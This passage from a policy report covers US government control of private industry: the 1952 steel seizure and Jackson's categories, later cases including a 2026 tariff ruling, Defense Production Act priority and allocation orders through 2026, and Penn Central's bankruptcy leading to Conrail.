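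Vinson's legal argument was that Congress had ordered Truman to carry out two policies when it approved huge sums for weapons and set up controls on wages and prices. A strike would have defeated the weapons program, and the price increase the companies wanted would have defeated the controls. By seizing the mills temporarily, Truman had preserved both policies until Congress could decide what to do. Vinson compared this to a court that freezes a situation while it considers a case. He listed many presidents who had acted first and received approval later, including Lincoln, who seized the rail and telegraph lines leading to Washington in the Civil War.

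He also pointed out that no law prohibited the seizure. Congress had chosen not to put a seizure power in the Taft-Hartley Act, but it had not barred presidents from ever seizing a plant. He thought Truman had followed a procedure that Congress approved, since Congress had kept the Wage Stabilization Board's role in labor disputes when it renewed the Defense Production Act in 1951.

Vinson made a strong case that there was an emergency, but he was less convincing about why Congress could not have dealt with it. Congress was in session and could have passed a law in the eight weeks between the seizure and the ruling. Its inaction may have meant that members were content to let Truman take the blame. Truman had also told Congress that he saw no need for it to act immediately, so its silence is weak evidence that he was carrying out its wishes.

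### The strike

The government returned the mills after the ruling, and the steelworkers walked out. They stayed out for 53 days, according to Time (2011), and settled on terms similar to those the union had proposed almost four months earlier. Truman asked Congress for a seizure law in June. Congress instead asked him to use the Taft-Hartley Act, but he did not.

The companies won in court but still paid roughly what they had refused to pay. Government control had delayed the strike without bringing the two sides any closer. While it lasted, each side could hope to do better by waiting, because the companies expected a court to return their mills and the union expected Sawyer to raise wages.

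No court tested Lovett's prediction of an immediate shortage. The companies had chosen to argue that the president lacked the power to seize the mills, and the majority agreed, however serious the emergency was. An owner who challenges a seizure on this ground does not have to prove that the government has exaggerated the danger, which would be difficult when much of the evidence is secret.

### The categories in later cases

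The Supreme Court first relied heavily on Jackson's categories in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Iran had released 52 American hostages under an agreement that required the United States to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts. President Reagan suspended the claims by executive order, and an engineering company that was suing Iran objected.

The Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets presidents control foreign-owned property and transactions in a declared emergency, did not authorize Reagan to suspend the claims. It upheld his order anyway, because presidents had often settled citizens' claims against foreign governments, and Congress had passed laws to help carry out such settlements without objecting to the practice. Justice Rehnquist wrote that presidential acts fall along a spectrum, from those Congress has clearly authorized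 to those it has clearly prohibited, and do not always fit neatly into one of Jackson's three categories.

In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled against the military commissions that George W. Bush had set up to try prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. It held that their procedures broke the law Congress had passed on military justice, and it cited Jackson for the rule that a president may not ignore valid limits Congress has set on his war powers. In a separate opinion, Justice Kennedy applied the three categories and placed the case in the third, where the president acts against the will of Congress.

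*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. The International Court of Justice had ruled that American courts must review his case and others like it, because the police had not told the prisoners they could contact their consulate. President Bush ordered state courts to comply. His lawyers argued that the treaties behind the ruling authorized the order, or at least that Congress had accepted similar acts before. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It held that the treaties had no force in American courts until Congress passed a law to carry them out, and it treated the president's attempt to carry them out alone as contrary to the will of Congress.

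A president can win even when he acts against a law passed by Congress. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a law gave Americans born in Jerusalem the right to have Israel listed as their place of birth in their passports. The State Department refused to list it because the United States had not taken a position on which country had sovereignty over the city. The Court sided with the president, holding that the Constitution gives him alone the power to recognize foreign states and their territory. This exception is unlikely to help a president who wants to take over a company, because Congress clearly has power over private property and industry. Even Vinson accepted that Congress could end the steel seizure.

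### The 2026 tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Total rates on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. Small businesses and a group of states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

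The government conceded that presidents have no power of their own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so it had to show that Congress had authorized them. The act allows a president to "regulate" imports, and the government argued that a tariff is a way of regulating them.

Chief Justice Roberts and five colleagues agreed on the reasons the act did not authorize tariffs. The act lists many powers but does not mention tariffs or duties. The government could not name any other law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The sentence that grants the power to regulate also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional. No president had used the act for tariffs in almost fifty years.

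Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but without a majority. Under this doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch can use an extraordinary power, and a vague or general law is not enough. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts in this part of the opinion. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough.

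Even Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch sees it as a rule that protects Congress and can require a court to reject a reading that the words alone would support. Barrett sees it as part of reading a law sensibly, since people would expect Congress to make the biggest decisions itself. She worried that under Gorsuch's version, judges might refuse to recognize a power that Congress had actually granted.

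Six justices seem to accept some version of the major questions doctrine, though only three of them thought it counted against the tariffs. Earlier majorities had used it, for example to stop President Biden from canceling $430 billion of student debt in 2023. According to Gorsuch, the dissenters in the tariff case also accepted it in principle. Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that the act was clear enough to satisfy the doctrine, or that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

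Roberts used Jackson's 1952 opinion to answer one of the government's main arguments, that courts should read emergency laws generously because Congress meant them for events nobody could foresee. He quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and noted that dozens of emergencies under IEEPA were still in force, including one dating from the Iranian hostage crisis. This passage also had only three votes, though the Court had rejected a very similar argument in the student debt case.

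A president who wanted to control a company under IEEPA would face a different question from the one about tariffs. The act lets him "direct and compel" certain dealings in property, but only if a foreign country or citizen has an interest in it. The majority did not define how far the power to regulate imports goes, but its decision shows that a president with a declared emergency and a broadly worded statute can still fail to persuade a court that Congress authorized his actions. It is harder to predict how the same justices would read another emergency law. Gorsuch pointed out that all three liberal justices in the majority had read a different emergency law much more generously when Biden relied on it to cancel student debt.

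### Can courts choose the category they want?

Critics say Jackson's framework does not tell a judge how to decide which category a case belongs to. The hardest cases are those in which Congress has passed laws on the subject but has not addressed the president's specific action. A judge can say that Congress has shown general support, that it has been silent, or that by allowing some acts it has ruled out the rest.

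The steel case gives some support to this criticism. Jackson and Vinson drew different conclusions from the same seizure laws. Jackson inferred that Congress had limited seizures to the situations those laws described. Vinson inferred that if Congress allowed the government to seize a single plant over a missed order, it could hardly have meant to forbid a seizure to save the entire defense program. The Court's reasoning in *Dames & Moore* was closer to Vinson's. The Court treated laws on related subjects as a sign that Congress approved of the president's actions, even though none of those laws authorized them.

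Rejected proposals are also hard to interpret, because members can vote against a bill if they dislike the idea or if they consider it unnecessary. Frankfurter thought it very important that Congress had turned down a seizure power in 1947. But Vinson described a 1941 debate in which some senators opposed a similar proposal because they believed the president already had the power.

Defenders can reply that the evidence usually favors one reading. In the steel case, Frankfurter looked beyond the vote and quoted committee reports and speeches showing that both supporters and opponents of the Taft-Hartley Act understood that a president would have to ask Congress for permission to seize an industry. Reagan, by contrast, did something presidents had long done with help from Congress. Someone who knew this history could have predicted both results, though perhaps not with great confidence.

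Under Jackson's categories, a president's lawyers must look for a statute that authorizes the action, and a company's lawyers must look for signs that Congress considered the power and withheld it. This is more useful than an argument about how serious the emergency is, which the government will nearly always win because it has most of the information. If Congress dislikes how a court has read its silence, it can pass a clearer law.

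The president's veto weakens this last point. A president can veto a law that takes away a power he wants to keep, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. Gorsuch made this argument in the tariff case, where he wrote that Congress may find it almost impossible to recover a power once a court has decided that a doubtful statute gave it away. Truman promised to respect whatever Congress decided about the steel mills, but a president who had won in court would have no legal duty to make the same promise. Jackson wrote near the end of his opinion that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers", because he knew that judges could not solve this problem by themselves.

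## Orders under the Defense Production Act, 1950–2026

Congress dropped the requisition power from the Defense Production Act in 1953, a year after the steel ruling, but kept priority orders, which presidents have relied on ever since.

The act became law on September 8, 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. It revived many of the economic powers that Congress had granted in the Second World War and then let lapse. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) lists seven original titles, of which three are still in force.

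| Title | Powers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority and allocation orders | In force |
| II | Requisition of materials and property | Lapsed June 30, 1953 |
| III | Loans, purchases and other finance to expand production | In force |
| IV | Price and wage controls | Lapsed April 30, 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Lapsed April 30, 1953 |
| VI | Control of consumer and real estate credit | Lapsed June 30, 1953 |
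| VII | Definitions, demands for information, voluntary agreements, review of foreign takeovers | In force |

Only Title I lets the government force a company to do work for it. Under Title III, the government can lend money to companies that agree to take part, guarantee their loans, promise to buy their output or install equipment in their plants. Title VII lets the government demand information. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, under an executive order that has since been rescinded. A company that receives such a demand has to answer questions but does not have to make or deliver anything.

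### How a priority order works

The secretary of defense, energy or homeland security determines in writing that a program, such as building military aircraft, promotes the national defense. Agencies can then put a rating on their orders for that program. A DO rating puts an order ahead of all ordinary orders, and a DX rating, which few programs receive, puts it ahead of DO orders as well. A program code follows the rating, so a supplier knows that an order marked DO-A1 is for aircraft.

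The Commerce Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), cover most industrial goods. A rated order must include a signature, a statement that it is certified for national defense and a specific delivery date, so "as soon as possible" is not enough. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, though after a disaster the agency can demand an answer in as little as six hours.

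Suppliers must normally accept rated orders, and they may not charge more or set different terms than they would for a comparable private customer. They have to delay private customers' work only if they would otherwise miss the rated order's delivery date.

The supplier must also put the same rating on its own orders for parts. A company that makes a navigation system under a DO-A3 order has to send DO-A3 orders to its chip suppliers, who pass the rating on to theirs. The government therefore gets priority even at companies it has never dealt with.

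A supplier must reject an order if it cannot meet the date, or if the order would delay rated work of equal or higher priority that it has already accepted. It then has to offer the earliest date it can manage. Being busy with private customers is not a valid reason. Under section 700.13 of the regulations, a supplier may also choose to refuse an order in five situations:

- The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
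- The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.
- The buyer is a private company that makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Filling the order would break another Commerce Department rule or order issued under the same laws.

All five apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so a supplier can use them more safely against another company than against an administration determined to get what it wants.

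If a rated order makes a company late on a private contract, the customer cannot collect damages for the delay. This protection holds even if a court later finds the order invalid. But Neenan and Nicastro point out that it does not cover every claim by people injured by a product. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, for the cost of settling veterans' claims.

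Willfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the possibility of prison might worry its executives.

### How an allocation order works

Commerce's rules describe three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. An allotment limits how much of a material can go to a particular use. A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it, which can include cutting production of one item or diverting materials to another.

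An allocation order must have a start and an end date. The company cannot refuse it on the five grounds that apply to priority orders. If it cannot comply fully, it has to explain why and comply as far as it can. The criminal penalty and the protection from customers' claims are the same as for priority orders.

The act sets stricter conditions for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that without such control, meeting defense needs would disrupt the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship" (the statute, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service).

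The government also cannot use any part of Title I to control wages or prices unless Congress approves. It cannot use Title I for employment contracts either, so a company's engineers remain free to quit.

Allocation orders are more like the wartime controls of the 1940s than priority orders are. A directive to stop making a product, for example, would resemble the 1942 order that closed the gold mines, whose owners received no compensation.

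### Metals, missiles and natural gas

During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power in Title I to ration aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian producers. It has seldom used that power since. Neenan and Nicastro cite a Homeland Security report, published before the pandemic, that found no allocation action since the end of the Cold War. The power supports one standing program, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines commit planes for military use in a crisis in exchange for preference for the Pentagon's peacetime business.

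Priority ratings, by contrast, became routine. The Pentagon puts them in nearly all eligible contracts, and has used them for the B-2 bomber, Air Force One and mine-resistant vehicles. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025), an audit for Congress, counted more than 2.5 million ratings by selected agencies in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or roughly 1,000 a day. Most of these suppliers probably already wanted the contract and treated the rating as just another clause.

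In January 2001, the Clinton administration used the act to order gas companies to keep supplying Pacific Gas and Electric, California's largest gas and electric utility. The state was facing blackouts, and the utility was so short of cash that suppliers were reluctant to sell to it. The Bush administration briefly extended the orders. Under the Commerce Department's rules for industrial goods, a supplier can normally refuse a buyer that cannot meet its payment terms. The gas orders removed that choice, so the companies had to take a credit risk they had tried to avoid.

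### The pandemic orders

On March 27, 2020, President Trump directed the secretary of health and human services to make General Motors accept and prioritize federal contracts for ventilators. In *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order Under the Defense Production*, Trump (2020) called the negotiations with GM "productive" but complained that the company "was wasting time".

GM was already preparing to build ventilators in Indiana with a small manufacturer, Ventec, so the order did not bring GM into the work, though it may have helped GM and the government agree on a price sooner. In April the government signed a contract for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each. The priority rating was probably more useful once production began, because it obliged suppliers to put ventilator parts ahead of other work.

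On April 2, Trump authorized officials to use the act to obtain as many N95 respirators as they thought necessary from 3M, a major manufacturer. The White House also wanted the company to stop exporting American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. On April 6, 3M agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, but it kept exporting. In this case the act seems to have worked mainly as a threat in a negotiation.

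The same month, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) restricted exports of certain respirators, surgical masks and gloves. The agency could release a shipment for export, return it for sale in the United States or buy it under a rated order. This was a rare use of the allocation power, since FEMA was deciding where goods went after a foreign customer had ordered them.

Trump also signed an order on April 28 to keep meat plants open after outbreaks had closed several large ones. The order gave the secretary of agriculture the act's powers over meat and poultry processors but did not require any plant to reopen. The Agriculture Department pressed companies to reopen but apparently never issued a formal order to any plant.

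Health officials told GAO that by September 2020 companies had delivered nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators on rated contracts, and FEMA officials reported similar progress on 166.5 million respirators. A year later, agencies had rated 73 contracts and orders for the pandemic, according to a second GAO audit. These supported vaccine manufacturing and prioritized more than 800 million N95 respirators. Separate projects to expand production, many with Title III money, raised the country's capacity to make N95s by more than 50 million a month.

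It is hard to know how many of these goods would have arrived anyway. GM and 3M were willing to sell to the government, and the totals include everything companies delivered under rated contracts, whether or not the rating made a difference. Companies that received awards under the act told GAO that the act gave them timely access to materials and let them expand faster than they could have alone. This is plausible, since ratings help most when a supplier is short of parts. But some of these companies had also received federal money, so their accounts do not separate the effects of the ratings and the funding.

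A rating also does not immediately increase the supply of a scarce part. It gives the part to one customer and makes another wait, which is a clear gain only if the first customer needs it more. The Department of Health and Human Services had little experience making such choices before 2020 and had to set up offices to review requests for ratings.

### Can the government order something new?

GM did not sell ventilators before the pandemic. If it had refused to make them, a court might have had to decide whether Title I can compel a company to make a product outside its normal business.

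The Department of Homeland Security and its agency FEMA believe that the government can use the act to order a company to make something it has never sold. The best support for their view is section 101, which lets the president require "any person he finds to be capable" to accept and perform a contract. GM had factories, engineers and a partner with a working design, so it was arguably capable of making ventilators even though it had never sold one. The act also defines services to include the development of critical technology, which suggests that Congress meant to cover more than the goods a company already sells.

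James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, disagrees. According to Rozenshtein, Baker argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted to make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply. On this reading, "capable" identifies which companies in a line of business must take an order, without making every company with suitable staff and machines a potential defense supplier.

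The regulations offer some support to both sides. They let a company refuse an order for "an item not supplied", which is close to Baker's position, but they let the Commerce Department take that exemption away. The department can do this only if the statute gives it the power, so the regulations cannot settle the question. The major questions doctrine, which three justices applied to tariffs in 2026, would favor Baker if a court thought the government was claiming an extraordinary power. The government could answer that Congress wrote this act specifically to let presidents direct industry.

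Baker's reading seems more likely to hold up for unusual demands than for modest ones. A judge would probably have little sympathy for a mask factory that refused to make a slightly different mask. A company that had to design something new, or hire people with different skills, would have a much better case. Between these extremes, the outcome may depend on how each side describes the product. That would have been true if the Pentagon had carried out its February 2026 threat to use the act against Anthropic.

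Companies also have practical reasons for rarely bringing such cases. A company that refuses an order risks prosecution, while one that complies is protected from its customers' claims even if the order turns out to be unlawful. Rozenshtein expects a company that objects to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block the order, as the steel companies did in 1952. Baker adds that the government can often get what it wants in talks simply because the company knows the law is available.

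### What counts as national defense

Every major power in the act depends on the meaning of "national defense". In 1950, the definition covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. It now includes energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress made these changes, so a president who uses the act after a hurricane is not necessarily interpreting it too broadly.

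Presidents have used this freedom for very different purposes. Biden used it to support clean energy, and some members of Congress introduced bills to ban the use of the act for solar panels and electric vehicles. But the act's own findings recommend solar, wind and other renewable sources to strengthen domestic energy supplies. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, suggests that a truly socialist president would find the act useful.

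In April 2026, Trump declared that natural gas pipelines, processing and storage were essential to national defense, which allowed him to support them under Title III. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that in October his administration planned to use the act's funds to increase oil refining and lower fuel prices, and that experts doubted the plan would work. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money was also going to a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

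The administration also turned to the act for weapons. On June 11, Trump told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Title VII requires this finding before the government can bring companies together to make voluntary agreements, which give them some protection from antitrust law. The finding did not itself order anyone to produce munitions.

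The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 included about $30.4 billion for the act, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. The total is more than nine times what the agencies in GAO's audit invested under Title III during the seven years the audit covered.

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the act has become a general tool for intervening in the economy. He says presidents of both parties use an ever-expanding idea of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. Defenders think a broad law is necessary because the country cannot know in advance which goods it will run short of. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025), called the act an important tool for responding to emergencies and bringing supply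 chains back to the United States.

The pandemic is good evidence for the defenders, because under the 1950 definition the government would have had a harder time claiming that ventilators for civilian hospitals were a defense need. Their argument is much weaker for projects meant to lower fuel prices, where the benefit to the armed forces may be small and the political benefit obvious. Grabow's criticism is also mainly about subsidies, which need money from Congress. A priority order makes a company serve the government first and requires no grant.

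### Renewal

Congress has renewed the act's temporary provisions at least 53 times. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) identifies two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. After the second lapse, Congress extended the act to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30.

In August 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) proposed moving the date again, to December 11, as part of a temporary spending bill. The Senate passed the bill 90–6 and the House 370–48, and it became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). As of December 5, Congress had apparently not passed another extension.

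In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill with a longer renewal, to September 2031. The bill would also limit the president's use of the priority power to addressing a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. That could be a weaker limit than it appears, since dozens of declared emergencies are still in force and a president might find one to fit many defense programs. The bill had no Senate counterpart as of mid-August. In June, Hill (2026) separately proposed, in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, adding a simple extension to 2031 to the annual defense bill, the kind of law Congress used to renew the act in December 2025.

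If the act lapses, the government will lose the power to issue new orders under Title I. Companies' protection from customers' claims is permanent, as are the rules on voluntary agreements and the review of foreign takeovers. Congress could renew the act retroactively, as it did in 1991 after a lapse that covered the entire Gulf War.

In January 1991, during that war, President George H. W. Bush gave the Commerce Department authority to rate orders under the Selective Service Act as a substitute for the Defense Production Act. The Selective Service Act does not expire in the same way. Its priority power is narrower, but it also contains the seizure power that Truman chose not to use against the steel companies.

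## Penn Central's collapse and the creation of Conrail, 1970–1987

Penn Central, the largest railroad in the United States, filed for bankruptcy on June 21, 1970, two years after the Pennsylvania and New York Central railroads merged to form it. Other railroads in the Northeast and Midwest also failed. Congress responded by creating a new company, Conrail, and requiring the bankrupt railroads to transfer their lines to it. The old owners lost these lines permanently, unlike the owners of the railroads taken over in 1917.

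### Why Penn Central could not close

A company that loses money and has no prospect of recovering would normally close and sell its assets to pay its creditors. But Penn Central had about 20,000 miles of track and served 55 percent of the nation's manufacturing plants, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974). More than a fifth of all freight cars loaded in the country passed over its lines. Closing it would also have hurt other railroads, which were involved in over 70 percent of its traffic, and commuters would have lost their trains.

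A court therefore appointed trustees to run the railroad while they looked for a way to make it profitable. In February 1971 the trustees reported that Penn Central had to provide some services that could not make a profit, "no matter who the operator is". They wanted public authorities to end these obligations or pay for the services.

*Economic Viability of Conrail* (Dayton, 1986), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, describes how the railroads declined. Trucks took their most valuable freight as the interstate highways spread. Regulators made it hard for the railroads to change prices or abandon lines, so the railroads put off repairs to save money, and the worse service drove away more customers.

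Penn Central lost about $851 million between mid-1970 and the end of 1973. Its older creditors were in a bad position because the railroad had to pay them after it paid the debts it ran up in bankruptcy. The trustees were also using up assets. In one case, they sold $7.4 million of securities to meet operating expenses, and the money was gone by the time the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit heard the appeal.

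Earlier rulings gave the creditors some protection by normally allowing a railroad to stop operating if it could run only at a loss. But its owners and creditors may have to accept losses for a reasonable time while someone tries to save it. By 1974 a district court thought there was a significant possibility that this time had run out or soon would.

### What a money-losing railroad is worth

The usual way to value a business is to estimate its future profits. By that method Penn Central was worth nothing, but it owned land and equipment that others would buy. A study for the trustees valued its assets at about $3.5 billion if sold to non-rail users and about $13.6 billion if kept in use as a railroad.

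The higher figure cannot have come from expected profits. Judge Fullam, who oversaw the bankruptcy, wrote that keeping such a railroad running made financial sense only if it could become profitable again, or if the government was likely to take it and pay for its value as an assembled system. The whole system might cost more than its scrap value because a continuous route between two cities is hard to assemble.

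Scrap value is also hard to calculate, because nobody could sell thousands of miles of track at once. When Penn Central took over the bankrupt New Haven railroad, regulators estimated the proceeds from selling the New Haven's assets over six years, deducted the cost of selling them and discounted the total to its present value. At a discount rate of 8 percent, for example, assets that would sell for $100 million a year for six years have a present value of about $462 million, before selling costs. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the regulators' calculation in 1970.

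Delay reduces the value further. Penn Central's losses through 1973 equaled almost a quarter of the trustees' estimate of its scrap value, so creditors who expected no profits had good reason to want the railroad closed quickly.

### The Regional Rail Reorganization Act

The act became law on January 2, 1974, and set out a procedure for the bankrupt railroads:

1. Each bankruptcy court decided whether its railroad could recover under ordinary law and, if not, whether the act offered a fair process. A Special Court of three federal judges heard appeals.
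2. A new government corporation, the United States Railway Association, drew up a Final System Plan, which chose the lines that would survive.
3. The plan took effect unless either house of Congress rejected it within 60 days.
4. The new Consolidated Rail Corporation, or Conrail, deposited its securities with the Special Court. The court then had ten days to order the railroads to hand over the chosen property.
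5. Only after the transfer did the Special Court decide whether the payment was fair. It could award more securities or a judgment against Conrail, but not a judgment against the United States.

Until the plan took effect, a railroad could drop a line only if the association agreed and no state or local authority reasonably objected. The act allowed up to $500 million of the payment to be in government-backed bonds. Most of the rest would be shares in a company that had not yet begun operating. The creditors had no vote on the plan.

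### The creditors' lawsuit

Penn Central's creditors and its sole shareholder argued that the act took their property in two ways. It made the railroad keep operating while losses consumed its assets, which the courts called an "erosion taking". It would then make the railroad exchange its lines for securities of doubtful value, a "conveyance taking". The district court accepted the erosion claim and blocked the plan, because it believed Congress had meant to spend only the sums named in the act and the creditors therefore could not sue for more.

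The Supreme Court reversed this ruling, 7–2, in December 1974. Justice Brennan wrote that the creditors could sue in the Court of Claims under the Tucker Act, an older law that allows constitutional claims for money against the United States. The new act did not mention such suits, and he would not infer that Congress had abolished them. If the securities were worth less than the Constitution required, the government would owe the difference in cash, with interest from the date of the taking. Brennan thought a later payment was good enough because the creditors wanted only a fair price for the railroad.

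The House debate did not fit this reading very well. Representative Kuykendall had asked whether taxpayers could have to pay creditors' claims, and Representative Brock Adams, a manager of the bill, had assured him they could not. Adams later told the Supreme Court, on behalf of a group of members of Congress, "We did not repeal the Tucker Act." Brennan concluded that the exchange had concerned only the Special Court's powers and judgments against Conrail.

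Congress had authorized the railroad takeover, unlike the steel seizure of 1952. The creditors could therefore count on a claim for money, which meant they could not stop the plan. Clear legislation makes a takeover much harder to block, even if the payment is poor.

Justice Douglas, in dissent, compared the act to a fraudulent conveyance, in which a debtor moves assets out of its creditors' reach. He saw no reason to think Conrail could run the railroad at a profit if the trustees could not, so he considered its shares "only token payment". He was right about the shares at first, since government lawyers still called them valueless in 1980. But he also thought the act had ruled out a claim for cash against the government. The majority disagreed, and the creditors did much better as a result.

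### From $12 billion to $1.46 billion

In 1976 Congress also gave the old railroads certificates of value, which were government-backed promises to pay in cash whatever Conrail's securities did not cover. Under the U.S. Code's *Certificates of value*, each railroad would receive the scrap value of its property, plus compensation for any unconstitutional erosion of its value, minus other benefits it got from the act. The certificates earned 8 percent interest from April 1, 1976, when Conrail took over the lines.

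Penn Central had supplied about 80 percent of the property Conrail took. The government first valued Penn Central's share at about $500 million, while the company demanded about $12 billion, according to a memo to President Carter, *Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation* (Eizenstat and White, 1980). The company's demand was close to its trustees' estimate of value in continued railroad use. The government's figure was far below even their estimate of scrap value, though the trustees' study may have included property that Conrail did not take.

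By November 1980 both sides had reasons to settle. The case was costing the government about $20 million a year, and the government's lawyers thought the Special Court would probably set a value above $1.5 billion. Penn Central wanted cash, partly to help buy another company, and without a deal it would have had to restart negotiations after Carter left office. It also needed about $1.36 billion to redeem all the securities it had issued when it left bankruptcy in 1978.

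The two sides agreed on $1.46 billion, the Eno Center for Transportation reports. That was about an eighth of Penn Central's original demand and almost three times the government's first figure. With interest, it came to about $2.1 billion by early 1981. The creditors had won the right to claim for erosion, meaning their years of compulsory losses, but the settlement paid them nothing for it. A 1977 decision had made erosion difficult to prove, and the attorney general had refused to approve any payment for it.

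Penn Central also agreed to hand over its Conrail shares. Eizenstat and White expected critics to complain that this nationalized Conrail, and proposed to answer that Conrail had been nationalized in practice since the 1973 act. The Supreme Court had described Conrail in 1974 as basically a private enterprise, although federal officials and presidential appointees would fill eight of its fifteen board seats.

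The Special Court's *Matter of Valuation Proceedings, Etc* (1981) dealt with other railroads' claims, which continued into 1982. Dayton puts the government's total settlements with the bankrupt railroads at $2.8 billion.

### Losses, new rules and profits

Conrail started with more than 99,000 employees and 17,000 miles of routes. The Final System Plan predicted that Conrail would be profitable from 1979 with up to $2.1 billion in federal investment, according to GAO. But in *Conrail Faces Continuing Problems* (1978), GAO reported that the company expected to need another $1.3 billion.

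| Year | Operating income ($ million) | Net income ($ million) | Federal purchases of Conrail securities ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 (from April) | −173 | −246 | 484 |
| 1977 | −361 | −412 | 668 |
| 1978 | −386 | −430 | 774 |
| 1979 | −178 | −221 | 729 |
| 1980 | −187 | −244 | 490 |
| 1981 | 66 | 39 | 135 |
| 1982 | 49 | 174 | 0 |
| 1983 | 288 | 313 | 0 |
| 1984 | 466 | 500 | 0 |
| 1985 | 397 | 442 | 0 |

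*Source: Dayton.*

Conrail used the federal money to rebuild track and cover operating losses. It had essentially finished the major track work by 1980 but still lost $244 million that year.

Congress then passed the Staggers Rail Act of October 1980, which gave all railroads more freedom to set prices and made it easier for them to abandon lines. The Northeast Rail Service Act of August 1981 let Conrail drop unprofitable lines faster, give up commuter trains and end lifetime job protection. Its employees accepted wages about 12 percent below the national rail average for three years. Conrail passed profitability tests in 1983. If it had failed, the Department of Transportation would have had to start negotiating Conrail's transfer to other railroads in pieces.

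### Why Conrail recovered

Thompson (1985), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, lists several causes, including deregulation, lower wages, the end of commuter service and a cut in the workforce from about 100,000 to about 40,000. He also credits Stanley Crane, an experienced railroad manager who became chief executive on January 1, 1981. These causes cannot be separated by date, because the two new laws and Crane's arrival all came within ten months.

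Write-offs made Conrail's finances look better than those of an ordinary company with the same history. It had received its lines free of the old railroads' debts, and it did not have to start paying interest and dividends to the government until 1988. A buyer's offer in 1985 would have canceled $3.3 billion that Conrail owed the government, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Giving Conrail a Green Light*. But debt relief cannot explain the $653 million improvement in operating income between 1980 and 1984, because operating income leaves out interest.

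The wage concessions saved about $120 million a year, less than a fifth of the improvement. The job cuts probably saved much more. Federal money did help operations here, because the government paid benefits to workers who lost their jobs.

Conrail's first five years are good evidence that deregulation mattered. New track and large subsidies did not make it profitable under the old rules, much as Penn Central's trustees had predicted in 1971. GAO's *Railroad Regulation* (1990) also found that cost cutting, line sales and higher productivity had made the whole industry more competitive since the Staggers Act. One manager at Conrail could not have brought about that industry-wide change.

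*The Consumer Rail Equity Act* (Gattuso, 1987), a paper against bringing regulation back, quotes Crane as saying there would have been "no Conrail to sell today" without that act. Crane had an interest in keeping the new rules, but he was also giving up some of the credit for Conrail's recovery. His management may explain why Conrail used its new freedom so quickly, but it is less likely that he could have rescued the company while it still had to run the old services at the old prices.

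### The sale and the public's money

The 1981 act required the Department of Transportation to sell Conrail if it became profitable. In February 1985 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole chose a competitor, Norfolk Southern, which offered $1.2 billion. The department doubted that Conrail could survive alone.

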